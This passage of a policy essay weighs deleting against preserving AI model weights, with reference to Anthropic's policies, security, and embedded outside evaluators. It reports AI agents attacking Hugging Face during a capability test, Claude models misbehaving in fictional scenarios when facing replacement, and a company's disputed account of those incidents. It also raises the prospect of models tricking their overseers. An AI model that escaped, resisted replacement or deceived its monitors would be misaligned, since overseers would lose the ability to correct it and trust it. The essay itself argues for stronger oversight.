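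The 2023 policy already covered this kind of danger, distinguishing the risks of using a model from the risks of "merely possessing" one, which included theft and a model escaping while the company used it internally. The August 2026 risk report goes further, arguing that for the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic considers most relevant, the company's own use of its models is more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use.

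A halt to releases, such as the one Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leaves this danger in place. It may even make it worse if staff keep using the unreleased models for more of their work. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* relays an Axios interview with a researcher who expects models smarter than us to be able to trick us, which would defeat many current safety methods.

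Smallpox laboratories face a similar problem, since a virus can escape even if nobody tries to steal it. AI models therefore differ mainly from secret patents and bomb designs, which do nothing by themselves. Biologists keep viruses in secure laboratories, and AI companies can isolate their models in the same way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

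Deleting an AI model has an advantage over withholding it, because a deleted model can't escape. But someone first has to discover that the model is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test of their abilities, so a rule to delete dangerous models after testing would have come too late to stop them. Better isolation before the test might have prevented the attack. Deleting the models afterwards would also have made the attack harder to investigate, since researchers can learn a lot by running the same model again under controlled conditions.

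### Where suppression can still work

The comparison with earlier inventions is closest when one laboratory has an unpublished training method that its rivals are not close to finding. If the method made training ten times cheaper, publishing it would give rivals the equivalent of about 2.1 years of ordinary progress at the threefold annual rate of improvement, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. If only a few people know the method, they can keep it secret without giving up a model that customers already use.

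Deleting weights would do almost nothing to protect such a method, because the method exists in code and in people's heads. In 2023, Anthropic promised to restrict its most sensitive training techniques to staff who needed them, partly to prevent the spread of dangerous models. Mathur reports that the company is now moving more of its research into secure environments to protect these secrets.

The discoverers may still be wrong about how far ahead they are. Beren's complaint about imaginary lone geniuses applies to companies too, and a company has a commercial reason to believe its methods are unique. It can check the published literature, but not what its competitors are doing in private. It may also lose its lead when an employee moves to a competitor. The comparison with a lone inventor therefore holds best in the first months after a discovery, when few people know about it.

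Deletion is most useful against groups that could steal a model but could not pay to train one. A criminal group with $10 million, for example, could not finance a billion-dollar training run but might bribe an employee or break into a poorly protected computer. If the developer deletes the model, the group cannot steal it. The group might still download a comparable open-weight model a few months later, but those months could be enough to repair the most dangerous software flaws.

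Good security can give much of the same protection, although it is hard to know when security is good enough. Mathur reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been minor, and the company found them because it was looking, but a company can clearly have many weaknesses it doesn't know about. By 2025, Anthropic had defined two security standards. The stricter one was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company expected to need a higher standard against governments.

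### What Anthropic's policies say about deletion

By May 2025, deleting a model's weights was a last resort under Anthropic's policy. If the company could not immediately secure a dangerous model to the required standard, it would first try temporary measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If these did not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to need this only rarely, which was realistic because a company can usually copy the weights to a disconnected disk and lock it away, preventing most theft without destroying anything.

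Anthropic, by contrast, promised on 4 November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of any it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company existed. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Researchers can learn from old models, and some users value them. Some Claude models also misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, so making retirement less final might reduce that behaviour. The most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

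Anthropic promised to preserve weights while its 2025 policy was still in force, and the two could have conflicted. If the company had discovered that a model already in use was too dangerous to store safely, the policy would have required it to delete weights it had promised to preserve. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* makes no exception for dangerous models. However, it would not have prevented Anthropic from deleting a model it found to be too dangerous during training, before staff had used it much.

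The possible conflict ended on 24 February 2026, when the earlier policy was replaced by version 3.0, which has no clause about deleting weights. The new policy does not forbid deletion, and version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it considers them appropriate. But outsiders can no longer cite a written rule that would require deletion.

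Anthropic has begun to apply the preservation promise. On 5 January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the process described in Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that when a model is retired, the public normally loses access while the company keeps the weights. Paying customers can still use Claude Opus 3, however. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make other past models publicly available again at some point.

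Preserving an old model is usually a small risk. After three years at the threefold rate, a thief who stole the billion-dollar model's weights would save less than 4% of its original cost, and comparable open-weight models may already be free. The risk is greatest for a new model that can do something no other available model can. A sensible policy would therefore be to keep old weights by default but allow an exception for a recent model that the company can't secure. The 2025 deletion rule and the preservation promise could have worked together in this way if Anthropic had said which took priority.

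### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A company that keeps a model secret also hides any mistakes about how dangerous the model is. One remedy is to let a few outsiders see what the public cannot. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. By November Amodei wanted a law to require such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Mathur adds that regulators would have the power to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release.

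Embedded evaluators could see more than outsiders who review finished documents. Under version 3.0 of the policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a risk report and have 30 days to publish comments, including on whether the company was right to hide parts of it from the public. The policy requires this review only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers depend on what the company chose to write down, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch a test as it happens and ask why nobody had stopped it.

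Document reviews can still be useful. thezvi notes that METR questioned the methods of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, which is more informative than simple approval. A later version of the policy also commits Anthropic to disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to give a brief reason for it. This is close to the public log that Navaie proposed, and it could alert rivals in the same way.

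Companies may describe their own accidents too favourably. One of Calvin's complaints concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude attacking outside systems were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. Calvin says the company later retracted part or all of this. Misconfiguration may well have been a cause, but an independent evaluator with the test records could have checked that explanation before it reached Congress. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can examine a company's private records and publish their findings without publishing the weights.

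Each evaluator is also one more person who could leak a secret. Suppose everyone who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it each year. If five people know a training method, the chance of a leak within a year is about 5%, and telling five evaluators would raise it to almost 10%. If 300 employees already know how a model behaved in testing, the chance is about 95%, and telling five more people would hardly change it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a reason to give evaluators broad access to models, test results and incident records, and to be more careful with methods that few employees know.

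Evaluators can often judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing exactly how the company trained it. But they will sometimes need to know, because a new training method could make it harder to monitor what a model is doing. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses major new methods for this problem before using them. An outsider could not check that assessment without learning something about the method. The company could tell one or two evaluators and bind them to secrecy. This would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but it would allow someone without a stake in the method to object to its use.
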